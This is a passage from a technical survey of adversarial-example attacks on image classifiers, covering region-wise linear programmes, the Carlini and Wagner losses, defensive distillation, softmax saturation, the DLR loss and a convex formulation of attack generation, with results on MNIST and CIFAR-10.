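On LeNet, which had an accuracy of 99.08% on MNIST, the linear programme found an adversarial example within 20 pixel levels for 7.15% of test images. The L-BFGS attack found one for 1.32%, in about the same time per image. A fast gradient sign step of size 20 succeeded on only one of the 10,000 test images. Apart from rounding to whole pixel values, 7.15% is a lower bound on the true frequency, so the L-BFGS figure was too low by a factor of at least five. The comparison may understate how well the L-BFGS attack can perform, because Szegedy and colleagues designed it for the L2 norm, while Bastani and colleagues measured distances in the maximum norm and used an existing implementation.

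They then fine-tuned LeNet on adversarial examples from each method, in two rounds, and measured every network with both:

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-programme examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples removed a quarter of the adversarial examples as measured by the L-BFGS attack, but only 2.5% as measured by the linear programme. The network had become robust mainly to the attack that produced its training examples, which Bastani and colleagues call overfitting. Researchers should therefore test a defence against an attack that played no part in its training.

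Bastani and colleagues' own defence doesn't fully pass that test either. Fine-tuning on linear-programme examples lowered the frequency by 30% when measured with the linear programme, but by only 15% when measured with L-BFGS. Rounding often turned an adversarial image back into a harmless one, so they required the wrong class's logit to exceed every other by at least 3.0 in the linear programme's training examples. For the training examples from L-BFGS, which found far fewer with a larger lead, they required only 0.15. With ten classes, a lead of 3.0 guarantees the wrong class a probability of at least 0.69, while a lead of 0.15 guarantees only 0.11. Some of the benefit of training on the linear programme's examples may come from this larger lead.

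For CIFAR-10 they report only the linear programme's results. It found adversarial examples for 61.5% of test images on the Network in Network model, at an average distance of 2.82 pixel levels, and took 10 to 15 seconds per image. One round of fine-tuning lowered the frequency to 59.6% and raised the average distance to 3.88.

### A nearest adversarial input one region away

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show what a single region can miss. Let the true class have a constant logit of 4 and the rival have

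z_2 = ReLU(x_2 + 1) + 4 · ReLU(x_1 − 1)

At the starting point (0, 0), the unit that depends on x_2 is active and the other is not. The margin is 4 − 1 = 3. The two units divide the plane into four regions, each with its own affine margin:

| Region | Margin | A nearest adversarial input | Maximum-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 ≤ 1, x_2 ≥ −1 (contains the start) | 3 − x_2 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| x_1 ≥ 1, x_2 ≥ −1 | 7 − 4x_1 − x_2 | (1.4, 1.4) | 1.4 |
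| x_1 ≥ 1, x_2 ≤ −1 | 8 − 4x_1 | (2, −1) | 2 |
| x_1 ≤ 1, x_2 ≤ −1 | 4 | none | – |

The linear programme for the starting region returns 3, more than twice the true distance of 1.4. This is the correct answer for that region and equals the first-order distance. DeepFool stops at the same boundary point. The margin's gradient at the starting point is (0, −1), which does not show that x_1 matters. The second unit switches on only after x_1 passes 1, and the margin then begins to fall four times as fast.

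If another unit switched at x_2 = 2 and stopped the rival's logit from rising further, the starting region would contain no adversarial input. The programme would then have no solution, although the nearest adversarial input would still be 1.4 away.

### Searching neighbouring regions

The exact answer is the smallest perturbation found across all regions, but there are far too many regions to solve the problem in each one. Croce and Hein proposed solving it in a sample of them. For the L2 norm, the problem in each region is a quadratic programme (a convex quadratic objective with linear constraints), and for the L1 and maximum norms it is a linear programme.

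Croce and Hein sample random points and solve the linear programme in the region containing each point. They explain that moving from one region to the next along the decision boundary fails because the solution in a region usually lies where many of the region's faces meet. Any combination of the corresponding units could switch there, so the number of adjoining regions grows roughly exponentially with the number of faces. Random sampling favours large regions, which is useful because each programme then covers more of the input space.

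The search starts from DeepFool's adversarial example, which a binary search first moves back to the decision boundary. It then alternates between sampling around several good perturbations, each at most 1.5 times as long as the best, and sampling close to the best one. With the paper's settings, it examines at most 1,531 regions per image. In the small network above, a sample near (0, 3) with x_1 above 1 would be enough to find the closer adversarial input.

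Croce and Hein could compare their search and other attacks with an exact mixed-integer solver on two MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. Their search found the optimum for all 50 test images. The attack of Carlini and Wagner uses gradient descent to minimise the perturbation's size plus a penalty on the logits. Its perturbations were on average 3% and 7% larger than the optimum on the two networks, but about 45% larger on the worst image for each network. DeepFool's perturbations were 12% and 14% larger on average.

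No exact answer was available for the 18 larger networks, which had up to 10,240 hidden units. On 16 of them, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer than the search's. But for one MNIST network, the search gave perturbations at least 5% longer than Carlini and Wagner's on 79 of 1,000 images. After six more runs, each starting from the previous result, it found shorter perturbations than their attack on 24 of those 79.

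### Larger networks and much lower estimates

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, made the search practical for convolutional networks by reducing the memory it needs. Their largest network has 2.88 million units, and for a CIFAR-10 image, a matrix with one inequality per unit would take about 35 gigabytes in single precision. Their solver avoids storing this matrix because it needs only the matrix's products with vectors, which it computes using forward and backward passes through the network.

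The solver works on the dual problem, a maximisation problem whose value never exceeds the optimum in the region. Once the dual value passes the length of the best perturbation so far, the region cannot contain a better one, so the solver stops searching it. It also stops after 500 iterations, even if the solution is inexact, so Croce and colleagues run the network on the result to confirm that the label has changed.

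Their most striking result concerns an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples in the maximum norm and tested in L2. They compared the region search with DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps on the loss and returns to the allowed ball after each one. Projected gradient descent had 10,000 random starts per image. The table gives the estimated robust accuracy on 500 test images with pixels between 0 and 1:

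| L2 radius | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Projected gradient descent | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.2% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.8% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 90.4% | 53.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

Each figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so the lowest in each row is the closest to it. At a radius of 2.0, a researcher using the three established attacks would have concluded that the network withstands all perturbations for about half the images, but the true share is at most 3.2%. In earlier work, a combination of eleven attacks on the same network still left 35% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.5.

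Croce and colleagues describe the search as gradient-free, which is true only in a limited sense, because the coefficients in each programme are the network's gradients at the sampled point. However, these gradients are computed near the decision boundary instead of at the original image, and the search needs no step size.

The advantage was much smaller on other networks. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly better on average, and on the network with 2.88 million units the region search and projected gradient descent were within three percentage points of each other. The main argument for the region search is its worst-case performance. Across nine networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, its estimate was never more than 5 percentage points above the lowest one from any attack, while each of the other attacks was at least 50 points above it in some case.

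This reliability required long running times. For 500 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU, the region search took 150 hours, Carlini and Wagner's attack 55 hours, projected gradient descent 18 hours for each radius, and DeepFool less than a minute. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* left the region search out of its tests on a subset of ImageNet because the region search hardly scales to models of that size. The paper's own attack linearises the margin without enforcing the region's borders. On six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it reduced average L2 robust accuracy to 35.6%, while the region search reduced it to 37.0%, and projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack each reduced it to about 45%.

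Later work further reduced the computation needed for each region. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, solve one linear programme per region, then continue slightly past the border in the same direction to reach the next region. On 50 MNIST images, with an L1 budget and a network of 1,000 hidden units, the method found an adversarial example in 10% of cases that a commercial mixed-integer solver had not found within an hour. But even one linear programme per region becomes too slow as networks grow. A follow-up with the same title (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested random, untrained networks and found that the linear programmes gave the best results only for the shallowest and narrowest ones. On larger networks, plain gradient steps with occasional random restarts did better in the same two hours.

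## Saturated probabilities and the move to score margins, 2016 to 2025

The linear programmes in the previous section constrain logits, which are exactly linear inside a region. A gradient-based attack can use either logits or predicted probabilities, and the choice matters most when the classifier is confident.

The derivative of the true class's probability with respect to its own logit is p_y(1 − p_y). At p_y = 0.5 this is 0.25, and at p_y = 0.9975 it is 0.0025, which is 100 times smaller. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the pixels shrinks by the same factor. Researchers call a softmax in this state saturated.

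A linear classifier with two classes shows what saturation does to an estimate of distance. Let m be the margin at the input and g the dual norm of its gradient, so that the true distance to the boundary is m/g. The difference between the two probabilities is

p_1 − p_2 = tanh(m/2)

This gap is zero exactly where the margin is zero, but its gradient is the margin's gradient divided by 2cosh²(m/2). Linearising the gap therefore gives an estimated distance of

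tanh(m/2) · 2cosh²(m/2) / g = sinh(m) / g

For m = 6 and g = 2, the true distance is 3 and the estimate is about 100.9. A margin of 6 is not unusual, since it corresponds to a probability of 0.9975. The estimate is 18% too large at m = 1, about 34 times the true distance at m = 6 and about 1,100 times the true distance at m = 10.

The logarithms of the probabilities behave differently from each other. Here are the estimates for the same classifier, where class 1 is the true class:

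| Linearised quantity | Value at the boundary | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 3 |
| Probability gap, p_1 − p_2 | 0 | 100.9 |
| log p_1 | log 0.5 | 139.7 |
| log p_2 | log 0.5 | 2.66 |

When the margin m is large, log p_2 is almost exactly −m, so its gradient does not shrink as m grows. A targeted attack that lowers −log p_2 therefore keeps its gradient on confident inputs, at least in exact arithmetic, whereas an untargeted attack that raises −log p_1, the cross-entropy of the true class, has a tiny gradient there.

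With two classes, all these gradients lie along the same line. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so saturation does not affect it until the computer rounds the gradient to zero. An attack like DeepFool, which derives its step length from the gradient, would go 34 times too far here if it used the probability gap.

### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed a defence that saturates the softmax, although this was not its stated purpose. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

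p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence trains a first network at a high temperature and uses its probabilities as new labels for the training images. A second network with the same architecture then learns from these labels at the same temperature, but classifies new images at a temperature of 1. The idea was that the probabilities contain knowledge that helps a network generalise beyond its training data and so resist perturbations.

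In the first tests, the defence reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the success rate was 91% at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

The change in temperature explains most of this. During training, the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger to produce the same probabilities. At test time, the softmax no longer divides the logits by T, but they remain large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

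Multiplying the logits of the linear classifier above by 100 raises m from 6 to 600 and g from 2 to 200. The true distance is still 3, but the estimate from the probability gap is about 10²⁵⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient is zero, so the attack doesn't change the input.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes to a standard attack. On MNIST, the modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

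In their longer paper of the same year, Carlini and Wagner examined why each earlier attack had failed. The L-BFGS attack fails because its gradient rounds to zero. It works again if the attacker divides the logits by T or replaces the cross-entropy with a function of the logits. The targeted cross-entropy has a large gradient in exact arithmetic, so the gradient probably vanishes because the target's probability rounds to zero before the program takes its logarithm. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

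Using logits is not enough by itself. One earlier attack picks pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the others. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack does not change that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the predicted class. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant differences, so this attack failed on distilled networks too.

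### Seven functions for one constraint

Each of Carlini and Wagner's seven functions f replaces the constraint that the classifier picks the target class t. The attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where c is a positive weight. They tried all seven on 1,000 MNIST cases. In the table, softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of the ReLU, and the maxima run over every class i except the target. The hardest target is the wrong class that required the most effort for that image.

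| Function | Success, random target | Mean L2 distance | Success, hardest target | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the target, shifted | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| max(max p_i − p_t, 0) | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| softplus(max p_i − p_t) − log 2 | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability, shifted | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
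| max(max z_i − z_t, 0) | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| softplus(max z_i − z_t) − log 2 | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The distances are averaged over successful attacks only, so the small distances for the three functions of raw probabilities come from images that were easy to attack. Cross-entropy is the worst only among the four functions whose attacks always succeeded, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of all seven.

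The paper misprints two of the formulas. The cross-entropy has the wrong sign, and the other logarithmic function takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive. With the obvious corrections, both functions equal the cross-entropy plus a constant and have the same gradient, so it is unclear why their results differed.

The explanation for the failures is more convincing. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

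No single weight c suits both the flat and steep parts of such a curve. On the flat part, c must be very large for the attack to move the image, and it averaged a million for max(0.5 − p_t, 0). Once the image leaves the flat part, this weight makes the distance term negligible, and the attack changes the image in whatever way raises the probability fastest.

### The logit margin and its confidence parameter

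Carlini and Wagner chose the sixth function and added a parameter κ:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, the function reaches zero when the target's logit ties for the largest, and the logits with z_t ≥ z_k for every k form a convex set. The set of adversarial examples is the same as before, but the slope of the function that describes it, with respect to the logits, no longer depends on the classifier's confidence.

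This function also fixes the penalty method's error in the earlier three-class example, where cross-entropy gave a perturbation of (1, 0.28) instead of (1, 0). The third class is already behind the target there, so it does not affect the maximum. With the squared L2 norm, as in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, and any c of at least 2, the minimiser is exactly (1, 0).

A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target's score exceeds every other class's score by κ. Beyond that margin the function is flat, so only the distance term matters. A large enough margin guarantees a minimum probability for the target, so κ can enforce that minimum without the softmax. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when looking for the smallest perturbation, and used larger values to make adversarial examples on an ordinary network that would also fool a distilled one.

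The remaining difficulty is choosing the weight c. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore use 20 steps of binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise over w, which can take any value.

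On undefended networks, with the easiest wrong class as the target, the mean L2 perturbation was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.17 against 0.85. Previous L2 attacks were typically 10 to 100 times faster.

On distilled networks, the attack succeeded on every image in all three norms. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. For a random target, distillation raised the mean L2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is not negligible, but it is far less protection than the earlier success rate of 0.5% had suggested.

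### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Many fixed-budget attacks still used the cross-entropy after 2016. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how misleading this can be. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent against a CIFAR-10 model defended with neural level sets. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, made the attack much more effective.

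The untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's function is the margin loss,

max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

Its global maximum within the budget is positive if an adversarial example exists there. It contains no exponentials, but multiplying the logits by a constant still multiplies the loss. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They therefore divide the margin by another difference of logits:

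DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits, and DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the loss. For example, if the first class is correct, logits of 9, 6 and 3 give −3/6 = −0.5, and so do logits of 900, 600 and 300. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and is positive only when it is wrong.

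The loss increases when the top two logits move closer together, but because of the denominator it also increases when the third falls further below them, which does not help change the prediction.

In a targeted version, the numerator is the target's logit minus the true class's, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest. If the denominator subtracted only the third-highest logit, and that logit was the target's, the loss would equal −1 whatever the logits were, so its gradient would be zero.

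Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist maximum-norm attacks, using a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the difference of logits ratio. With the best fixed step size, the margin loss and the ratio were nearly equal, at 50.42% and 50.47%. The main evidence for the ratio comes from individual models, where the margin loss was up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better. For L2 attacks, the losses differed little.

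The same paper introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. One attack uses the cross-entropy, one uses the targeted ratio, one repeatedly linearises the margin, and one makes random changes without using gradients.

### Rounding errors and rescaled logits

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, worked out when the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. This happens when exp(−Δ) rounds to zero, where Δ is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. The threshold for Δ is about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. In the neural level sets model, Δ is in the thousands, so the gradient would be zero even in 64-bit arithmetic.

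For TRADES, a method of training on adversarial examples, Δ stays below 10. The gradient of that model does not vanish, yet the cross-entropy still overestimates its robustness. Yu and Xu blame smaller rounding errors. Their remedy is to divide the logits by Δ before the softmax, so that the highest always leads the second-highest by 1:

loss = CE(T z / Δ, y), with T = 1

where CE is the cross-entropy. The program has to treat Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, with two classes, the rescaled difference would be 1 for every image, and the loss would have no gradient at all.

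The value T = 1 came from experiments. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derived the best value instead. If the absolute rounding error has a fixed upper limit, the relative error is smallest where the gradient is largest. With two classes and a correct prediction, the gradient is proportional to

(T / Δ) / (1 + exp(T))

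Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives T = 1 + exp(−T), so T is about 1.28. With more classes, the best T depends on all the logits, and the attack recomputes it at every step. For ten classes, the best T is about 2.1 when the other nine logits are equal.

Rounding to zero certainly explains the failure on neural level sets. The evidence that smaller rounding errors matter is weaker. Yu and Xu repeated their attack on the TRADES model in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, and the robustness measured by projected gradient descent hardly changed. They take this as a reason not to use higher precision, but it also counts against their explanation, because 64-bit arithmetic removes nearly all the rounding error. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, at Δ = 6 with two classes, rounding p_y changes 1 − p_y by only about one part in 80,000.

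Rescaling has another effect that may matter more. When the prediction is correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

If Δ is 6 and the second-best rival is one logit behind the best, the second-best has 37% of the best rival's weight before the rescaling and 85% after it. The attack therefore works on several rivals at once. In another of Yu and Xu's experiments, the attack became stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient, which fits this account.

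### Where the margin loss did worse

Yu and colleagues compared the losses on 30 combinations of model and norm, with 100 steps of projected gradient descent for each. In 12 of them, the margin loss left a higher robust accuracy than the cross-entropy, so it was the weaker attack. The table lists the neural level sets model first, then all 12. Norms are L∞ unless otherwise marked, and "rescaled" is the cross-entropy with the recomputed T.

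| Defence | Data | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Rescaled | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA training | CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| YOPO | CIFAR-10 | 46.05% | 47.02% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| Fast adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.75% | 45.81% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Decoupling direction and norm | CIFAR-10, L2 | 66.56% | 67.00% | 66.49% | 66.44% |
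| MMA training | CIFAR-10, L2 | 66.22% | 66.58% | 66.16% | 66.09% |
| Progressive hardening | CIFAR-100 | 26.18% | 26.69% | 25.16% | 24.57% |
| Robustness library | ImageNet | 32.16% | 32.24% | 30.08% | 29.22% |
| Uncovering limits | MNIST | 96.55% | 96.64% | 96.51% | 96.31% |
| MMA training | MNIST | 95.09% | 95.33% | 94.80% | 91.40% |
| TRADES | MNIST | 93.69% | 93.88% | 93.62% | 92.71% |
| Robust optimization | MNIST | 93.06% | 93.19% | 93.07% | 90.85% |
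| Fast adversarial training | MNIST | 86.82% | 86.96% | 86.59% | 82.93% |

The neural level sets model classifies 81.30% of unperturbed images correctly, and the cross-entropy attack lowered that by only about two percentage points. Replacing cross-entropy with the plain margin loss halved the model's estimated robustness. The difference of logits ratio loss was designed for models with badly scaled logits, but it was a weaker attack on this model than the plain margin loss, leaving accuracy five points higher, at 45.10%.

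Where the margin loss did worse than the cross-entropy, the difference was at most one percentage point. In the 17 cases that the table leaves out, it did better by 0.3 to 2.7 points. It is therefore the safer choice if an evaluator can run only one of the two. Its weakness, as Yu and Xu also observe, is that it accounts for only the strongest rival class at each step.

The rescaled cross-entropy was nearly always better than the ordinary one. The printed figures show it 0.01 points worse on the MNIST model from robust optimization, which contradicts the claim that it was always better. Deriving T instead of fixing it at 1 rarely changed the result by more than 0.1 points.

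A better-scaled loss is not always enough. For the CIFAR-10 model from MMA training, in the maximum norm, AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy is still seven points lower than the rescaled loss's estimate, which suggests another kind of gradient masking.

### Zero gradients without a defence

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found saturated outputs in classifiers trained without a defence against adversarial examples. The classifiers decide whether a voter has filled in a small oval on a scanned ballot. This two-class task is easy, and the trained networks often assign one class a probability of exactly 1.

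One experiment used projected gradient descent on 500 marked and 500 blank ovals. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly marked and clearly blank ovals, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. For a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for every marked oval but for none of the blank ones. For a linear classifier, it was not zero for any image.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros through the last layer by hand. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability should be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the program returned 0 for it and 1 for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the vector of correct labels. Here that was (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), so the gradient at the pixels was also zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

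The difference of 97.8 in the first image is slightly below the 32-bit limit of 103.3 that Yu and Xu calculated. Their limit includes the smallest numbers the format can represent, which it stores less precisely and some software rounds to zero.

The failed attacks also gave impossible results. Mahmood and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 on a harder dataset that included ambiguous marks. Under the cross-entropy attack, its robust accuracy rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255. A larger budget can only help an attacker, and true robust accuracy at 255/255 must be zero because the attacker can replace the whole image.

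The difference of logits ratio needs at least three classes, so they kept only its numerator, which is the margin loss. Robust accuracy then fell to zero at every budget they tried. The two losses gave similar results at most budgets for the linear classifier and the two transformer networks, which did not have this problem.

### When the highest loss is not an error

The cross-entropy also has a fault that exact arithmetic would not fix. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, traces it to the different aims of training and attack. Up to a constant factor, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Minimising this bound is safe in training because the error cannot exceed it, but an attacker who maximises it may raise the bound while the error stays at 0.

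His example has the same form as the two ten-class outputs in the first section. An attacker can reach either a correct output that gives the true class a probability of 0.11 or a wrong output that gives it 0.49.

The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the correct output and 0.71 for the wrong one. An attack that globally maximises the cross-entropy will therefore select the correct output, and the model will appear to have withstood the attack. As the number of classes grows, the true class can rank first with an even smaller probability, so the cross-entropy of a correct output can grow without limit, while that of the wrong output stays near log 2. The margin loss is −0.10 for the correct output and 0.04 for the wrong one, so maximising it selects the wrong output, as the attack should.

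Robey's remedy is to solve the equivalent problem from the first section, maximising z_k − z_y separately for each wrong class k and keeping the largest result. The proof of equivalence does not require the network to be linear or the maximisation problems to be convex.

The same proof would work for the probability gap p_k − p_y, since it always has the same sign as z_k − z_y. The equivalence therefore supports comparing the true class with one rival at a time, but the reason to compare logits rather than probabilities is still that probabilities saturate.

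The algorithm first appeared in the paper by Robey and colleagues. For each wrong class k, it starts from a random perturbation and takes gradient steps to increase z_k − z_y, returning to the allowed set after each step. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest value of z_k − z_y. This takes about K times as much computation as following a single loss, but it runs a full search for every wrong class, including those that do not yet have the highest score among the wrong classes.

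For nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on a public leaderboard, 30 steps per class gave robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's. Croce and Hein's targeted attack did equally well with 30 steps, so the result is better evidence for searching one class at a time than for this particular algorithm. The equivalence also holds only if each search finds the global maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network may miss.

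## Attack generation written as a convex programme, 2017 to 2018

The attacks described so far differ in the function they approximate, in the norm, and in whether they fix the size of the perturbation or minimise it. In March 2018, Balda and colleagues showed that several of them solve versions of one small convex problem. In December, in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, they extended the idea to more attacks and to networks that output numbers or images instead of classes. Hein and Andriushchenko had already solved nearly the same problem in 2017, with the limits on pixel values included, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*.

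### The network's label and the viewer's label

An adversarial example has to change the network's answer without changing a person's. Balda and colleagues write both requirements as conditions on classifiers. Let f_k be the network's score for class k and y the class it predicts at x. They treat the human viewer as a second classifier, an "oracle" with scores h_k, and look for a δ that satisfies

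min over k ≠ y of [f_y(x + δ) − f_k(x + δ)] < 0

min over k ≠ y of [h_y(x + δ) − h_k(x + δ)] > 0

Under the first condition some other class overtakes y for the network, and under the second y still leads for the viewer. An attacker can't use either directly, because the first is not convex and nobody has a formula for the second. Balda and colleagues therefore linearise the first and replace the second with a bound on the perturbation's norm. With m for the network's margin at x and g for its gradient, the problem becomes

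find δ such that m + g · δ < 0 and ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

The solutions are the overlap of a half-space and a ball. Both are convex, so the overlap is too.

*Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Balda Cañizares, 2019), a thesis that includes the work of both papers, gives a reason for the norm bound. A robust oracle's scores change by an amount at most proportional to the size of the perturbation, so a small enough perturbation cannot change its answer. For such an ε, every perturbation within the norm bound meets the viewer's condition, but the bound excludes many changes that a viewer would not mind, such as moving the whole image one pixel to the left, which can have a large norm. How small ε has to be depends on the image, and the programme does not determine it.

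### When the programme has no solution

The two constraints can conflict. Balda and colleagues prove that the programme is infeasible if

ε‖g‖_* < m

The proof uses the same bound as the first-order distance. No allowed δ can lower the linearised margin by more than ε‖g‖_*, so the margin stays positive.

Suppose that an image has two pixels, the margin is 0.6, the margin's gradient is (0.3, −0.5), and the budget bounds the perturbation's maximum norm. The gradient's dual norm is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can lower the linearised margin by at most 0.4, which leaves 0.2, so the programme is infeasible. The linearised margin can reach zero at a budget of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, with the perturbation (−0.75, 0.75), and a larger budget allows it to become negative.

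Balda and colleagues conclude that an adversarial perturbation must have a norm of at least m/‖g‖_*. This bound holds for the linearised margin, but not necessarily for the network's actual margin.

When there are more than two classes, the programme uses the smallest margin at x, which is the margin over the class with the second-highest score, and that margin's gradient. In the DeepFool example from an earlier section, the runner-up had margin 1 and gradient norm 0.5, and a third class had margin 2 and gradient norm 5. With an L2 budget of 1, the programme for the runner-up is infeasible because a perturbation can lower its linearised margin of 1 by at most 0.5. But a perturbation of any length above 0.4 can make the linearised margin over the third class negative. The theorem rules out a label change in the linearised network only if its condition holds for every rival class, so the attacker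 has to check each one.

### Two ways out

If both constraints cannot hold, the attacker can keep one and come as close as possible to satisfying the other. The first option keeps the budget:

minimise m + g · δ subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Balda and colleagues call this the gradient-based norm-constrained method. It always has a solution, and the solution has a closed form. Let q = p/(p − 1), so that the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. Hölder's inequality limits the possible fall in the margin:

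−g · δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p

The two sides are equal when every δ_i has the opposite sign to g_i and a size proportional to |g_i|^(q−1). A vector with entries |g_i|^(q−1) has a p-norm of ‖g‖_q^(q−1), because p(q − 1) = q. Scaling it to length ε gives

δ_i = −ε sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

The directions for the maximum norm, L2 and L1 are in the earlier table of first-order distances. In the two-pixel example with a budget of 0.5, the solution is (−0.5, 0.5). It leaves a linearised margin of 0.2, so the network probably still gives the right answer.

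The second option keeps the label change and minimises the norm, which is the problem behind the first-order distance. The solution has the same direction as before, and setting ε = m/‖g‖_q gives its length:

δ_i = −m sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^q

Both *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* and the thesis print the last exponent as q − 1 instead of q. In the example, the printed formula gives (−0.6, 0.6), which leaves a margin of 0.12 and fails.

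For a single rival class, the solution to the norm-constrained problem differs only in length from the solution to the problem posed by DeepFool and by Hein and Andriushchenko, so rescaling one gives the other. The December paper points out this difference in length but still calls the problems "fundamentally different", which seems too strong. The choice between them depends on which failure is more acceptable, since the norm-constrained problem may leave the label unchanged, while the other may produce a perturbation large enough to see.

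Choosing which function to linearise and which constraint to keep yields most of the earlier attacks. The table below adapts the list in the December paper. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size. With a random offset, the attack computes the gradient at a random point near the current one.

| Attack | Function linearised | Constraint kept | Repeated | Random offset |
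|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Cross-entropy | Budget | No | No |
| Basic iterative method | Cross-entropy | Budget | Yes | No |
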